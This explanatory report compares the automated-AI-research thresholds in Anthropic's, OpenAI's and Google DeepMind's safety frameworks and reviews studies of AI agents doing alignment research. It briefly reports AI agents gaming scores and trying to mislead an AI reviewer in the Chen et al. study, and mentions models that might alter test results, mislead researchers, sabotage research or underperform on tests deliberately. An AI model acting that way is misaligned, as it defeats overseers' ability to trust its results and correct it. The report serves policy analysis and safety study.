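Version 3.0 replaced the two research thresholds with a single Automated R&D threshold, which is closer to AI R&D-5. A model would cross the new threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. The ability to replace the entire research staff would not be enough by itself.

### The Automated R&D threshold

By July, Anthropic had added replacement as a second way to cross the threshold. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the general concern as AI that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams. The concern covers fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI R&D. It considers this easier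 to assess than the other fields and likely to suit the strengths of current AI, and it thinks rapid progress in AI could quickly lead to the other threats.

The replacement route requires that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factof of five of the cost of those staff. If the staff cost $1 billion a year, an AI that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would count. The condition concerns what the models could do, so it can be met without Anthropic dismissing anyone.

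This threshold is far higher than AI R&D-4, which concerned one entry-level job and had no limit on cost. An AI that did 95% of the work but still needed people to choose the experiments would not meet it, however much it sped them up, because it would not substitute for the whole staff.

The acceleration route can cover such a system. It applies only if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities as a whole to improve at least twice as fast as a baseline rate. The baseline is either the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect or the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, whichever is higher. Using at least three generations prevents one unusually good model from setting the baseline.

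It must also be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend would lead to further acceleration if it continued. A company that doubled its pace by buying chips or hiring people would not cross the threshold. This fixes a weakness in AI R&D-5, whose growth figure did not separate AI's work from the effect of more computing power. However, the July text has no equivalent of the 1,000-fold figure. Outsiders would have to estimate both the baseline and the cause of the acceleration to check Anthropic's judgment.

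A system can cross the threshold by one route and not the other. An AI that only just met the cost limit would cross by replacement but, like an expensive TEDAI, might add little to the pace of research. A very fast assistant that depended on people for judgment might cross by acceleration without coming close to replacing them.

Anthropic says it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further, but concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It revised the wording in April and again in July, so a comparison with the threshold needs a version number, as does a comparison with an ASL. Anthropic suggests that earlier or more measurable thresholds with less demanding safeguards might be sensible, but version 3.4 does not include any for AI research.

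### Bowman's mapping

Sam Bowman published *The Checklist* in September 2024, while Anthropic still applied ASLs to models and six weeks before version 2.0. He expected Anthropic's best models to be at ASL-2, ASL-3 or perhaps the early stages of ASL-4 before TAI, and "solidly at ASL-4" once they started to qualify as TAI. Broadly superhuman models would need ASL-5 precautions. Elsewhere in the essay, he treats early TAI and ASL-4 as the same thing.

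Bowman himself pointed out the main weakness of the mapping, which is that it assumes risk and capability rise together in a fairly predictable way. He wrote that nothing guaranteed this, because Anthropic defined ASLs by the protection a model warranted. He took his list of goals more seriously than the division into periods.

The assumption could fail in two ways. A model might become dangerous before it is broadly capable, for example by learning enough biology to help a state weapons program while still being unable to do most office jobs. Bowman's mapping partly accounts for this, since it allows for early ASL-4 models that are not TAI. Alternatively, a model might be broadly capable but less dangerous than expected, because society has built better defenses or the model is too expensive for criminals to run.

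Under Anthropic's 2023 guess at what ASL-4 would mean, AI that can do every remote job would probably be at least ASL-4. It could do AI research, so its weights would probably give a malicious developer a massive boost, which alone would meet the threshold. But an ASL-4 model can't necessarily do every remote job, because it could reach ASL-4 through hacking or self-replication and still be unable to do many of those jobs.

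TAI matches ASL-4 less closely under version 2.2. By definition, TAI could do the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, so it would cross the AI R&D-4 threshold, which required ASL-3 security and an affirmative case. To require ASL-4 security, TAI would also have to accelerate AI progress dramatically or greatly improve a state's weapons program. Both seem likely for AI with such broad skills, but neither is part of Bowman's definition, and very expensive TAI might not accelerate AI progress.

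Version 3.4 has no ASL-4, so TAI can't be classed at that level. The nearest equivalent is the Automated R&D threshold, which TAI would cross by being able to replace Anthropic's researchers, provided it cost no more than five times as much as they do. Bowman expected developers to restrict what their models could access, but this would not keep TAI below the threshold, because the replacement route depends on what a model is able to do, even if its developer restricts it.

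It is less clear that TAI would cross the threshold by accelerating progress. Anthropic requires both that the pace of progress double and that the trend seem likely to steepen. If progress sped up and then stayed at the new pace, the second condition might not be met, and Bowman did not expect explosive self-improvement in the period he matched with ASL-4.

In Bowman's weaker sense, "early TAI" is AI that can automate large parts of research. Such AI would not cross the threshold by replacing researchers. A safety method designed for it could be needed well before Anthropic announced that a model had crossed the threshold.

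The ASL-5 half of the mapping never had much to refer to. The 2023 policy's row for ASL-5 and above was empty. AI R&D-5 did not fill the gap, since the minimum security it required was ASL-4. In version 3.4, no research threshold lies above Automated R&D, so affordable TAI and far more capable AI would cross the same threshold. Bowman considered the difference between the two crucial because he thought a developer that had not solved the main safety problems by the superhuman stage would be unlikely to recover from its mistakes.

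Two of Bowman's more practical predictions have held up better than the numbers. He expected early TAI to need security against all but the most sophisticated attacks by states, which is close to RAND's SL4. Anthropic now recommends that the industry use roughly SL4 security for models that cross the Automated R&D threshold. Bowman also expected that, at ASL-4, Anthropic would no longer be able to list detailed criteria in advance and would have to write safety cases. Anthropic has since moved from lists of controls to arguments for safety, but it did not tie the change to ASL-4.

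### Greenblatt's mapping

Greenblatt gave only rough ASL equivalents for his capability levels, and called them speculation. He guessed that a 3x AI would be late ASL-3 or early ASL-4, and that a 10x AI would be early ASL-5 or perhaps late ASL-4. He thought TEDAI, his label for AI that outperforms top human experts, should be ASL-5 or higher.

He also did not want to use ASLs as his main scale because Anthropic had not defined them above ASL-3 and intended to define them by the safeguards a model needed, which he expected to be mostly about security. He had already seen confusion about this cause problems in conversation. Version 2.1 supported his expectation a few months later. It tied AI R&D-5 to the ASL-4 Security Standard and reserved ASL-4 deployment rules for weapons.

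Words like "early" and "late", which Bowman uses too, imply that a model rises gradually through ASL-4. They have no meaning in Anthropic's later policies. Under versions 2.0 to 2.2, a model either had or had not crossed a threshold, and each threshold had fixed requirements.

Greenblatt thought the 3x AI probably would not be ASL-4 for AI R&D, but might be for biology or hacking. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy later set separate thresholds for different capabilities, but Anthropic never set one for hacking in that series of policies. It listed hacking as a capability to investigate, with no fixed threshold or safeguards, so no model could have reached ASL-4 through its hacking ability.

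The table tests both writers' guesses against the research thresholds alone. A model could need stronger safeguards for other reasons.

| Label | Published guess | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Automated R&D threshold, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | Late ASL-3 or early ASL-4 | Probably below AI R&D-4 | Probably not crossed |
| 10x AI | Late ASL-4 or early ASL-5 | Probably crosses AI R&D-5, so at least ASL-4 security | Probably crossed by acceleration |
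| TAI | Solidly ASL-4 | Crosses AI R&D-4, so ASL-3 security and an affirmative case; may also cross AI R&D-5 | Crossed by replacement if cheap enough |
| TEDAI | ASL-5 or higher | Crosses AI R&D-4 and probably AI R&D-5 | Crossed by replacement |
| Broadly superhuman AI | ASL-5 | Crosses AI R&D-4 and probably AI R&D-5 | Crossed by replacement if cheap enough |

The 3x AI falls short of the threshold because Greenblatt pictured it as a weak junior engineer, which could hardly automate even an entry-level research job in full. He also roughly estimated that tripling labor would less than double the rate of AI progress, so a 3x AI probably wouldn't qualify through acceleration either.

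His guess for the 10x AI fits version 2.2 better. He expected this AI to more than double the rate of progress, which would have taken it past the AI R&D-5 threshold. Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security at that threshold and thought stronger security might be necessary. That is about as close to "late ASL-4 or early ASL-5" as the policy allowed. Under version 3.4, the same AI would probably cross the threshold by acceleration, provided nothing else slowed progress at the same time. It might not cross the threshold by replacement, because a 10x AI can depend on people to direct its work.

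TEDAI is the closest match to the replacement route among the labels in Greenblatt's original list. Both Greenblatt and Anthropic allow a model to cost up to five times as much as the people it replaces. Anthropic's threshold is lower because a model only has to replace Anthropic's own research scientists and engineers, who are not all the best in the world, and needs no skill in law, medicine or other unrelated professions.

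Greenblatt later commented that he wished he had included AI capable of fully automating AI R&D as a separate level. With a limit on cost, that level would be nearly the same as Anthropic's replacement route. A researcher with a plan for such systems can compare the plan directly with the Automated R&D threshold, without using an ASL.

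## Is an automated alignment researcher "High", "Critical" or neither in OpenAI's framework?

An automated alignment researcher could be High, Critical or neither, because OpenAI has no threshold for alignment research. The nearest threshold is for AI that speeds up AI research in general. Whether an automated alignment researcher would meet it depends on how good the system is, how many copies OpenAI runs and what work OpenAI gives them.

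### High and Critical in each category

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes High as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical as capability that could create unprecedented ones. Both descriptions concern harm, so OpenAI has to define the two levels separately for each category.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
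| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks when given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as a strong engineering assistant for every OpenAI researcher | Can fully automate AI R&D |

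A model can be Critical in one category and below High in another. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Sol is Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement.

These definitions come from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, which appears to be the latest published version. OpenAI released a separate governance document in May 2026 to cover new legal requirements, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. When OpenAI later assessed its model Astra for hacking ability, it used version 2's definition of Critical.

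Version 2 was also the first to track self-improvement separately. OpenAI had combined it with long-range autonomy and self-replication in a category called Model Autonomy. The company separated them because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities is a distinct danger and needs different tests.

### The self-improvement thresholds

A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would. The baseline is how those researchers worked in 2024, so help from tools they already had then doesn't count.

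High is defined by a model's impact across the company, so several mediocre assistants together might have as much impact as one good engineer. Because the definition specifies an engineer, a model could also reach High by writing code and running experiments while people made all the scientific decisions.

A model reaches Critical if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI gives two indicators, either of which is enough:

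- The leading indicator, meant as an early sign, is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator, visible only afterwards, is that the model causes "a generational model improvement" in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must also continue "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, sped up to four weeks.

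At the High threshold, OpenAI lists only tighter security as a safeguard for self-improvement. For cybersecurity, it also requires protection against misuse and, when it uses a model internally on a large scale, against misalignment. The lack of a misalignment safeguard for self-improvement is odd, because that threshold is about AI that does research inside the company, where sabotage by the AI is a more obvious danger than misuse by customers.

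Another part of the framework partly fills the gap. OpenAI lists a report on safeguards against misalignment, for any model at High or Critical, as a possible response to AI that can act for long periods without human direction. OpenAI also went beyond the minimum with GPT-6.2 Astra, its first publicly released model at High for self-improvement. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that such a model could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments, and says it has expanded its monitoring for misalignment.

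At Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, pointed out that OpenAI had not specified them when it published version 2. OpenAI would stop because new capabilities and risks might appear faster than its oversight could identify and handle them. By the time it reaches High, OpenAI thinks it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical.

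### Three readings of the 2023 goal

OpenAI announced its goal of a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher 21 months before it published these thresholds. The phrase could describe an assistant, a replacement for one researcher or a whole workforce.

An assistant would write code and run experiments for a person who decides what to study. It would be High if OpenAI's researchers gained as much from it as from a mid-career engineer. OpenAI's "automated research intern" is such an assistant, and it could be High even if each copy is as junior as the name suggests, because one researcher can use several copies. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organization logs 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every eight hours of human labor. That figure measures how long the agents work, which may be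 very different from how much they contribute, and researchers rarely use them for high-level planning. An assistant useful only for alignment would probably fall short of High, because it would do little for researchers working on anything else.

A full replacement for one researcher would also choose questions and interpret surprising results. If it could do the engineering as well, and OpenAI could afford a copy for each of its researchers, it would very likely be High. It would be roughly human-level, so it would not meet the leading indicator for Critical, which requires a superhuman system. That indicator does not match OpenAI's summary of Critical as full automation of its staff's work, because AI that was only as good as the staff could do that. Such AI would count as Critical only if progress became five times as fast.

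The workforce reading fits OpenAI's plan best, since the company intended to run its automated researcher on vast amounts of computing power. But it is unclear whether thousands of copies amount to "a superhuman research-scientist agent" if each is only human-level but the group might outperform any human team. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this problem by specifying how good, how fast and how numerous the copies must be to count as a superhuman AI researcher.

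The lagging indicator doesn't depend on how anyone counts the copies, but it measures only improvements in AI models. If OpenAI assigned all the copies to alignment, as it planned in 2023, its models might improve no faster than before. The company could then have the world's largest research workforce without meeting the indicator.

OpenAI could reassign those copies to capability research at any time, so their current assignment is a poor guide to the risk. OpenAI designs its tests to approximate the full capability that someone could draw out of a model. By that principle, it would test what the copies could do for AI R&D, whatever they were working on.

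| Reading | High? | Critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Yes, if it helps researchers across the company as much as a mid-career engineer would | Unlikely |
| Replacement for one researcher | Very likely, if OpenAI can afford one for each researcher | Not by the leading indicator; by the lagging one only if progress becomes five times as fast |
| Workforce of copies | Almost certainly, if the copies can also do capability research | Unclear by the leading indicator; by the lagging one only if they make models improve five times as fast |

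### Criticism of the Critical threshold

The May 2026 blog post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argued that the Critical threshold comes too late, that nobody can measure it, and that OpenAI judges its own compliance.

According to the post, the leading indicator comes too late because a model meets it only after surpassing the best human researchers. The lagging indicator might come even later. If "several months" means six, OpenAI could make about 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it had to stop, which the post rounds up to three years. The post also notes that Anthropic uses a doubling of the pace rather than OpenAI's fivefold increase.

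The comparison with Anthropic is limited because the companies attach different consequences to their thresholds. OpenAI says it will halt development, while Anthropic recommends security at roughly RAND's SL4 and a strong argument for safety. A company could reasonably tighten security well before it would stop work. OpenAI also commits to preparing safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, and to using extreme caution with models it forecasts will reach Critical. These commitments make the problem less severe, but they rely on OpenAI making good forecasts about a threshold it has defined only loosely.

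The complaint about self-certification is well supported. According to the post, the GPT-5.5 system card lists outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. Mowshowitz's account of the GPT-6.2 card, six months later, again lists them only for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI promises independent testing only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Its Safety Advisory Group, its leaders and a board committee help oversee these decisions, but all are part of the company.

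OpenAI's one reasonable excuse for relying on its own judgment is that much of the evidence about self-improvement concerns how productive its researchers are, which outsiders cannot see without access to the company. But that is a reason to give auditors access, and it does not make OpenAI's judgment more reliable.

The post complains that OpenAI never defines a generation of models, explains how to tell when two advances are equivalent, or says how long "several months" is. OpenAI gives no test for the leading indicator. The post also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how fast the algorithms for initial training improve, which ranges from 4.5 to 14.3 months, roughly a factor of three. The post concludes that a fivefold acceleration lasting several months might go undetected because of this uncertainty.

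A threefold uncertainty would not by itself hide a fivefold change. The post's more convincing point is that many recent advances came from training after the initial stage, which researchers measure even less precisely. OpenAI's later publications suggest that it has not solved the problem. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists evaluations for Critical capabilities in biology and cybersecurity, but only for High capabilities in self-improvement.

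The post also objects to a clause it calls an "escape hatch". If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, conclude that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. Again, OpenAI would decide whether it had met these conditions.

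The post proposes that developers halt when a model's time horizon, on METR's measure, reaches two months, and that an independent body judge when this has happened. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. The two-month threshold is based on roughly how long a good researcher needs to produce a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, though the post acknowledges that the number is somewhat arbitrary. With time horizons doubling about every three and a half months, developers would have about two years to prepare, by the post's estimate.

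This would be much easier to check than OpenAI's definition, but it would measure something different. The result depends heavily on the tasks. Greenblatt estimated far longer time horizons for software work that is easy to check than for METR's tasks. A model could reach a two-month time horizon on one set of tasks and still be a poor scientist. An independent body would have to choose tasks that resemble research, including the parts that are hard to grade.

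OpenAI did not reply in the comments. One commenter asked about stopping immediately, and the post's author agreed that this would be ideal but thought a future red line was more politically acceptable. OpenAI came closest to answering in September, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote about safety frameworks in general. Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that he argued they might eventually need to become widely mandated standards, possibly with third-party auditors. Outside auditing would address self-certification, but auditors would still need a definition they could apply.

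### Does the threshold detect skill at alignment research?

OpenAI's definition of High refers to every researcher at the company, which includes those who work on safety. In principle, a model that was useless for alignment research would lose some credit for it. The tests behind the judgment are narrower. Mowshowitz lists five that OpenAI used for GPT-6.2 Astra:

- finding out why a research experiment failed, using its code and logs
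- writing a small program that runs faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip
- reducing the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy
- improving a trained model at a specified task, within a fixed budget
- building machine-learning models for competitions

All five measure work that people can score fairly easily, and none concerns alignment directly. But some alignment research looks very similar. If there is a good measure of deception, training a model to be less deceptive takes much the same skills as training it to do better at a specified task. Other alignment research has no such measure. For example, a researcher studying how a future system might hide its aims must judge which experiments would be informative about a system that nobody has built.

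Two studies from August 2026 tested these kinds of work separately, with very different results.

### Fixing failures that benchmarks can measure

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on ten common problems, including deception, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). The agents had to retrain small open models, with roughly two to seven billion parameters, to reduce one problem in each.

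For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of past research, proposed a method and wrote a short paper about it. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents shared their findings and started again. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

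A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. If a model behaved well on 60% of the questions before training and 80% afterwards, the method scored one half. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using the geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any one benchmark showed no improvement. They also disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

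The agents made progress on all ten problems. For every problem, their highest-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas. The researchers averaged two and a half years in the field, and each had written a paper on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

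The comparison heavily favored the agents, which could see their scores and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea and never learned how it did. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck probably inflated it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero, which suggests that even experienced researchers need to iterate. Chen and colleagues treat the result as support for a division of labor, not as a direct comparison. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find.

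Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. Surprisingly, the human ideas made no noticeable difference. At about $4 an hour, the agents were cheap enough to try so many methods that a good starting point hardly mattered.

The researchers also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods as involving cheating. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, it tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed proposals. None of the methods that the study reports came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

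In an early test closer to how a developer might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the agent had raised the model's score on a set of simulated conversations to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. These scores cover only the ten problems, so they don't mean the agent nearly reproduced Anthropic's alignment work as a whole.

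### Judging research proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can recognize a good idea for safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals and asked ten safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four scorers, who first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before discussion, a second researcher shared the first one's preference only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, and others from different expectations about how well a technique would work or from weighing importance and novelty differently.

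To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs in which a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other experienced researchers would choose the same proposal from these pairs 77% of the time.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. None of the other 18 models did significantly better than chance. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would typically score within about five percentage points of 50%, and the best of 19 guessing models would probably score close to 60%. Fable 5's lead could therefore be partly luck. However, its score rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, and rose by a similar amount in a second version of the test, which is some evidence that the lead is real.

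Many of the models' mistakes had simple causes. Some models changed their answers substantially when the proposals appeared in the opposite order. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the prompt, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared one. Better instructions or training might therefore close part of the gap.

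Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were both released after Fable 5 but scored within the range expected from guessing, so a newer model is not necessarily a better judge.

TASTE has serious limits as a test of research skill. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and nobody carried out the projects to see which succeeded. Discussion also helped the human score, and the models did not have it. A model that disagreed with the researchers might occasionally be right. But the test includes only the clearest cases, so near-chance scores are still evidence against letting AI choose safety projects.

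### Passing one test and failing the other

One model can succeed at the first kind of work and fail at the second. Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents that beat the human ideas in Chen and colleagues' study, yet it did no better than chance on TASTE. The results are compatible because the agents could test a bad idea in half an hour and move on, so they had little need for judgment.

This becomes harder as experiments grow slower and more expensive. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an AI has worked for days, and researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. An agent that can make only five attempts instead of 150 has to choose them well. If nobody has noticed the failure, the agent will have no benchmark to improve on.

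A system that is good at improving measurable results but poor at judging which problems matter would fit OpenAI's 2023 goal, if that goal is read as building an assistant for human researchers. It could do valuable alignment work as long as people decided which failures mattered and checked that the benchmarks measured them. It could also be High, since OpenAI's tests reward the ability to improve measurable results. A safety plan that relied on it to set its own research agenda would fail, however many copies OpenAI ran, because the copies would probably share the same poor judgment.

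A model might also have the opposite profile, excellent at choosing between proposals but unable to carry out an experiment. It could save a safety team months of work on bad projects, but it would probably score poorly on all five of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI might therefore rate it below High even if safety researchers came to depend on its advice.

Models also show poor judgment outside alignment research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals by six models with papers that AI researchers in four areas published in 2026. The models, which had access only to earlier literature, could often identify the tasks and general methods that researchers would take up, but they rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals furthest behind the human papers on expected chance of success.

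The more important division may therefore be between research that is easy to check and research that is hard to check, and both alignment and AI R&D include some of each. OpenAI's current tests for High can detect skill at the easily checked part of alignment research, because capability research uses the same skill, but they provide little evidence about the rest. A superhuman research scientist, OpenAI's leading indicator for Critical, would presumably need good judgment about capability research but might still lack good judgment about which safety problems matter.

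## Where do Google DeepMind and other developers draw the line on automated AI research?

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two thresholds for AI that does AI research, one for speeding up the work and one for taking it over. Both are Critical Capability Levels, the framework's main tier. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" (ML stands for machine learning) if its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. A model reaches "ML R&D automation level 1" if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

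These definitions come from version 3.1 of the framework, which was published in April 2026 and is still the latest version on Google DeepMind's public list. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published that October, assesses models against that version's levels.

Amazon has a threshold for full automation of AI research. Microsoft includes automated AI research in a broader category, and neither Meta nor xAI treats it as a separate risk category.

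### Judging by use and judging by ability

The acceleration level depends on what has already happened, while the automation level depends on what a model could do. A model that Google had trained but never used could not reach the acceleration level, however capable it was. The same model could reach that level after some months of use, without any change to its weights, or stay below it because Google ran short of chips or its researchers were slow to adopt the model. A model can reach the automation level even if Google never replaces anyone.

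Google DeepMind defines Critical Capability Levels as the minimal capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm. The acceleration level fits this definition awkwardly because it describes how a model has been used rather than what it can do.

For both levels, Google DeepMind may use information about how much it has sped up its own research, as well as test results. With most dangerous abilities, outsiders may try much harder than Google's testers to get harmful results from a model, so the testers have to leave a margin for error. But Google DeepMind does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into machine-learning research than it does, so its own researchers should be among the first to notice if a model could greatly accelerate that research.

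A company's overall progress is better evidence than a benchmark in two respects. OpenAI's tests for self-improvement mostly reward work that is easy to score, so a model could do well on them while choosing poor experiments, but those choices would show up in the company's progress. And if a model deliberately did badly on tests, months of useful work would still be hard to hide.

The drawback is that a developer could take months to confirm a speedup. If AI doubled Google's pace of progress in January and the company needed six months of results to be sure, by July it would have made as much progress as it used to make in a year, and it might already have replaced the model that caused the speedup.

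Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its Critical Capability Levels, intended to detect when a model might reach a level before the next full assessment. However, the company commits to a full assessment only before it first releases a new frontier model outside Google, and any acceleration of AI research would probably begin inside Google. It says it also manages risk at other points in development "as appropriate", so earlier checks are possible but not guaranteed.

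The delay matters because Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it uses a model at either level for high-risk internal work, such as automating AI research. That work is also what shows whether a model has reached the acceleration level, so the company could confirm that a safety case was due only after the model had been doing the work for some time. The automation level avoids this problem if the company can test a model's ability before using it for such work.

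In defining acceleration, Google DeepMind also doesn't specify how much faster "substantially" is, which years count as historical, or whether it means progress at Google or across the industry. Its plan to examine its own research suggests that it means progress at Google. If the historical baseline eventually included years when AI was already speeding up research, each new model would have to achieve more to count as a substantial acceleration. Anthropic guards against this by requiring a baseline without significant help from AI.

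In practice, the decision rests on a broad internal judgment. The report on Gemini 4 Argon includes a "holistic assessment" of research automation, which found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who analyzes such reports, argues that holistic assessments work in a company with a strong safety culture but fail completely if its leaders only want to appear safe. He thinks the three major labs' practical decisions have been reasonable so far.

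Outsiders have little ability to check how Google DeepMind applies its framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, notes that the company does not say when it would involve outside experts or what information they would receive. The review also criticizes the company for not saying who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. Both gaps matter especially for the acceleration level, because most of the evidence is about how Google works and only Google has it.

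### Why Google DeepMind expects systems to drive acceleration

Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It doesn't explain this at length, but ordinary research practice makes it plausible. A model that proposes an experiment needs access to the company's code and data, a way to run jobs on its computers, and a way to check the results. One model might write the code while another reviews it and a person decides which results to pursue. Improving how these models, tools and people work together could speed up research even if the models stayed the same.

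Google DeepMind recommends less security for model weights at the acceleration level than at the automation level. This is because a thief who stole only the weights of a model at the acceleration level would have to rebuild the surrounding tools and working methods, which makes the theft less useful.

Google DeepMind does not make the same allowance at the automation level, possibly because a model able to do a whole team's work might be able to rebuild the missing tools itself. Google DeepMind warns that such a model could let anyone with enough computing power quickly reach far more dangerous capabilities.

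If systems do drive acceleration, it is harder to tell which model has crossed the line. A research group might use three models together and replace one of them every few months. Its progress could double even though removing any one model might make little difference. The framework allows for this to some extent, since Google DeepMind tries to test models with the kinds of tools people will probably use with them. But testing one model with standard tools could still miss an advantage that depends on how Google itself works.

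Google DeepMind's safety researchers acknowledge a related problem in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Their plan for preventing misuse assumes that dangerous capabilities will appear in individual frontier models. If the danger came instead from combining several easily reproduced parts, restricting one part would not help, because an attacker could recreate it.

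### How the wording has changed since 2024

Google DeepMind's framework has had two levels for AI research since its first version. Originally, these levels described what a model could do, and they included a number, which made them easier to compare with other developers' thresholds.

| Version | Speeding up research | Taking over research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Could significantly accelerate research at a leading lab if widely used, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | Could fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of the cost of human labor |
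| 2.0 (February 2025) | Can accelerate AI development, or already has, so that progress is substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Can fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a competitive cost, compared with people who use AI tools |
| 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) | Has accelerated AI development so that progress is substantially faster than historical rates | Can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost |

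Google DeepMind changed the basis of its acceleration level from a model's ability to its use in two steps. Version 1.0 based the level on what would happen if a lab used the model widely, so an unused model could qualify. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) accepted either ability or a record of use. Since version 3.0, only a record of use has counted. Under the earlier versions, a model would have reached the level if Google believed it could double the pace of research, but now it doesn't qualify until that faster progress has happened.

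The change from three times to twice as fast did not necessarily lower the threshold, because the first figure referred only to algorithmic progress, while the second referred to AI progress as a whole, which also depends on computing power. With the growth rates in Anthropic's example, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress alone would exactly double the pace of overall progress, so the two thresholds would be equivalent.

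In version 3.0, Google DeepMind removed the figure of two and the dates from the definition. The change gives the company more freedom to weigh different kinds of evidence, but leaves outsiders no numbers with which to dispute its judgment. The figure still indicates what Google DeepMind once considered substantial, though it was only an example.

Version 3.1 made the cost condition for the automation level easier to meet. The earlier wording, "a fraction of human labor costs", would have excluded an AI that was only slightly cheaper than the people it replaced. Version 3.1 includes an AI that costs about the same. The condition is still stricter than Anthropic's replacement route, which allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the staff. If a research team cost $20 million a year, an AI that did its work for $60 million would be within Anthropic's limit but probably not within Google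 DeepMind's.

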